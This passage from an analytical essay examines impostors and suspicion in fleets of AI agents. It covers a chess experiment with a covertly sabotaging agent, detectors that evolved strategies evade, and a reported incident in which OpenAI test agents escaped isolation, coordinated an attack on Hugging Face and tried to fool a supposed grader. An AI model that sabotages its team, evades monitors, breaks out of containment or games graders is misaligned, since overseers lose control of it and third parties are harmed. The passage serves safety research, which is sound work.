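In the more detailed study, *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) had four copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro play chess as a team against a strong chess program. On each turn, the agents discussed four possible moves and chose one by vote. In some games, one agent secretly argued for a weak move, using strategies the researchers had improved by automated search. In others, a weak but honest player took one of the four places. The table gives the median final position over 20 games in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), where a positive number means the team was ahead. An agent playing alone scored 0.

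| Team | Not warned | Warned of a possible impostor |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest agents | +198 | +46.5 |
| One weak but honest player | +91 | +64 |
| Impostor with early strategies | −116 | +72 |
| Impostor with improved strategies | −284.5 | +145 |

When there was no impostor, the warning left the team about a pawn and a half worse off and made the agents produce 57% more thinking tokens, the text a model writes for itself while it reasons. Honest agents accused one another, and some concluded that they must be the impostor themselves. A warning in the prompt was enough to cause this, whether or not the agents felt fear.

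When there was an impostor, the warning helped the team by about 190 centipawns against the early strategies and 430 against the improved ones. Whether to warn the team therefore depends on how often there is an impostor, as it did for the sentries. On these figures, a warning is worthwhile if more than about 45% of games have an impostor using the early strategies, or 26% for the improved ones.

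Suppose instead that only one game in a hundred has an impostor, and that it uses the improved strategies. Without a warning, the team would lose about 480 centipawns to the impostor in that one game. A permanent warning would make the team lose about 15,000 over the other 99. The third premise would then be true, since suspicion would do about thirty times as much damage as the impostor. Adding up medians gives only a rough estimate, but the gap is very large.

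The evidence that the warning made the agents play worse is weaker than the table suggests. Warned teams did better with the most dangerous impostor than with no impostor, which may mean that chance can move these medians by 100 centipawns or so. Honest teams chose the best of the four moves only slightly less often with the warning (66.9% of the time) than without it (69.1%). Le Mercier and colleagues report a highly significant effect, but their test combined four statistics, including how much the agents thought before voting. The amount of thinking rose by 77%, which could account for much of the result and is better established than any decline in play.

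Berdoz and colleagues also found that groups of Qwen3-14B agents with no saboteurs among them did worse when the prompt mentioned possible saboteurs. They reached a valid agreement in 59.1% of runs with this warning and 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long when warned. However, the prompt without the warning told the agents that all of them were honest, so some of the difference may come from that reassurance, which an operator who cannot rule out impostors could not honestly give.

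The two experiments used different models and very different tasks, so warnings probably have a downside, though its size is uncertain. Neither experiment shows how an alarm would spread through a large group, because the researchers gave every agent the same warning at the start.

### Keeping the suspicion outside the group

Le Mercier and colleagues also tried a separate detector, a small language model that read the agents' discussion without joining it. In one version, it showed each agent the probability that each of its teammates was an impostor. This raised the result against the improved strategies from −284.5 to +30.5.

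When there was no impostor, the same report lowered the result from +198 to +93, although it correctly cleared nearly everyone. Some agents took a teammate being cleared as a sign that the teammate was good at chess. Agents that had preferred the best move to the majority's choice switched to the majority's choice 85% of the time after reading the report, compared with 31% without it.

The detector did much better when it gave the agents no information and expelled any agent it rated more likely than not to be an impostor. The team then scored +262, about as well as a team with no impostor. The detector removed the impostor in 89% of the games and expelled only one honest agent in all 20. But this test was somewhat easier than the others, because the same agent was the impostor for the whole game instead of a random agent on each turn.

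Not warning the other agents is also a risk. The detector took seven moves on average to expel the impostor, and until then the others had no reason to be careful. A chess team can survive a few bad moves, but a single harmful message may do serious damage in a fleet that controls a computer network. Detectors also go out of date. One that looked for certain pairs of words scored 0.99 out of 1 on the early strategies and only 0.02 once the strategies had evolved to avoid it.

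The American army could not have used this method, because its sentries were soldiers who also had to work with the men they were checking. Commanders could not warn the sentries without warning a large part of the army. An operator can give the warning to a detector and leave it out of the instances' prompts. For a fleet with a single operator, this is probably the best reason to doubt the third premise.

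### How the Hugging Face agents treated one another's messages

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to share a message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They used AI agents to do much of the reading and warn that they may have missed some of the agents' mistakes in doing so. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of one internal OpenAI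 model, which makes the incident a rare look at a large group of nearly identical instances. Wijk and colleagues describe no outside impostor, so the incident shows more about how these agents trust one another than about how they defend themselves against impostors.

The agents trusted strangers readily. New arrivals often joined whatever project was under way without much thought, and over 90% of the agents active on the board during the attack took part in it. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work that originally came from a single coordinator. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. At least one agent refused to take part in the attack because it judged that another agent's actions were malicious. An outsider who could post on the board would probably have found willing helpers.

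The agents also raised false alarms. Several accidentally set off automatic alerts and apologised to the others. One predicted, on very little evidence, when their systems would next reset, and urged another team to prepare. Other agents soon showed that the prediction was wrong. The board's written record probably helped, because any agent could compare a claim with what others had seen. By contrast, some stories about Skorzeny's men lasted for months.

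*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) describes similar behaviour in an experiment where agents could gossip about one another. As news of an agent's repeated cheating spread, the others cooperated with it less. Most of the models tested also cross-checked reports and gave little weight to invented criticism. But agents sometimes praised cheats or criticised those who had cooperated, so false gossip could still have hurt an honest agent.

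The agents began to worry about impersonation only on 13 July, more than four days after the first message. Anyone could post under any name, and one agent admitted that it had confused two names, posted as somebody else and set off an action by mistake. Another agent mentioned in its reasoning that someone might spoof names deliberately. Within about half an hour of the admission, an agent had posted a public key and a signed message. Eighteen others posted keys over the next two and a quarter hours, and the group had sent 429 signed messages by the end of the day.

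The agents used the signatures unevenly. One planned to sign only its most important messages. Another checked three signed messages before acting on them, but at least one agent apparently trusted a signature without checking it. No trusted authority had certified the keys, so they could show that the same agent was still using a name, but not that it had originally been entitled to that name.

The agents reacted much more mildly than the soldiers in the Ardennes did. They added a check that took little effort, and Wijk and colleagues do not describe a wave of accusations. But the known impersonation was an accident, and most of the agents had stopped running the day before. A deliberate impostor might have caused far more trouble while the agents were most active.

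### When every instance makes the same mistake

A fleet might try to catch impostors by asking several instances and following the majority. Suppose each instance has a 10% chance of accepting a particular impostor. If five instances make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong only 0.9% of the time. If they always make the same mistake, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, no better than a single instance.

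Shared mistakes also make false alarms worse. A genuine member can still work with 99% of a fleet if the other 1% independently reject it, but it cannot work with any instance if they all reject it for the same reason.

In the imitation tests described earlier, Claude Opus 4.6 caught none of GPT-5.4's imitations, so a GPT-5.4 impostor could have got past almost every member of an Opus fleet. Members of a GPT-5.4 fleet would more often have mistaken each other for impostors, since GPT-5.4 rejected most of its own copies.

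Shared mistakes also undermine the solution to the generals' problem. It works with up to f traitors, but somebody has to choose f in advance. An army might reasonably assume that at most three of its ten generals will turn traitor. But a planted instruction that turns one AI instance can probably turn every other instance that reads it, so the number of traitors could jump from one to nearly the whole fleet.

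The Hugging Face agents shared the mistaken belief that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI used no such grader, and the agents could have got full marks without hiding anything. For more than a day before the attack, most of the activity on the board went into trying to fool the grader. Using the same model may have contributed to this shared mistake, but the agents had also relied on the same research paper and read one another's messages. They had no easy way to test their belief about the grader, whereas they could disprove the forecast about resets by watching what happened.

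Agents with identical weights do not always reach the same judgement. When the chess detector reported that nobody looked suspicious, the agents correctly took this as reassurance in 28% of readings and as proof of their teammates' skill in 29%. In another 10%, they mistook a probability of zero for a sign of guilt. Instances in a fleet will probably share some errors, so a second instance's opinion is useful, but less so than a second sentry's. Asking a different model should help more, as long as it does not have the same weakness.

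If a warning turns out to be unfounded, an operator can remove it from every instance's prompt at once, though he would also have to clear any memories in which the instances had recorded it. American commanders could not withdraw a rumour that had already spread through the army. But a false warning would also reach the whole fleet at once, so it makes sense to test each warning on a few instances first and see whether they begin to reject genuine members.
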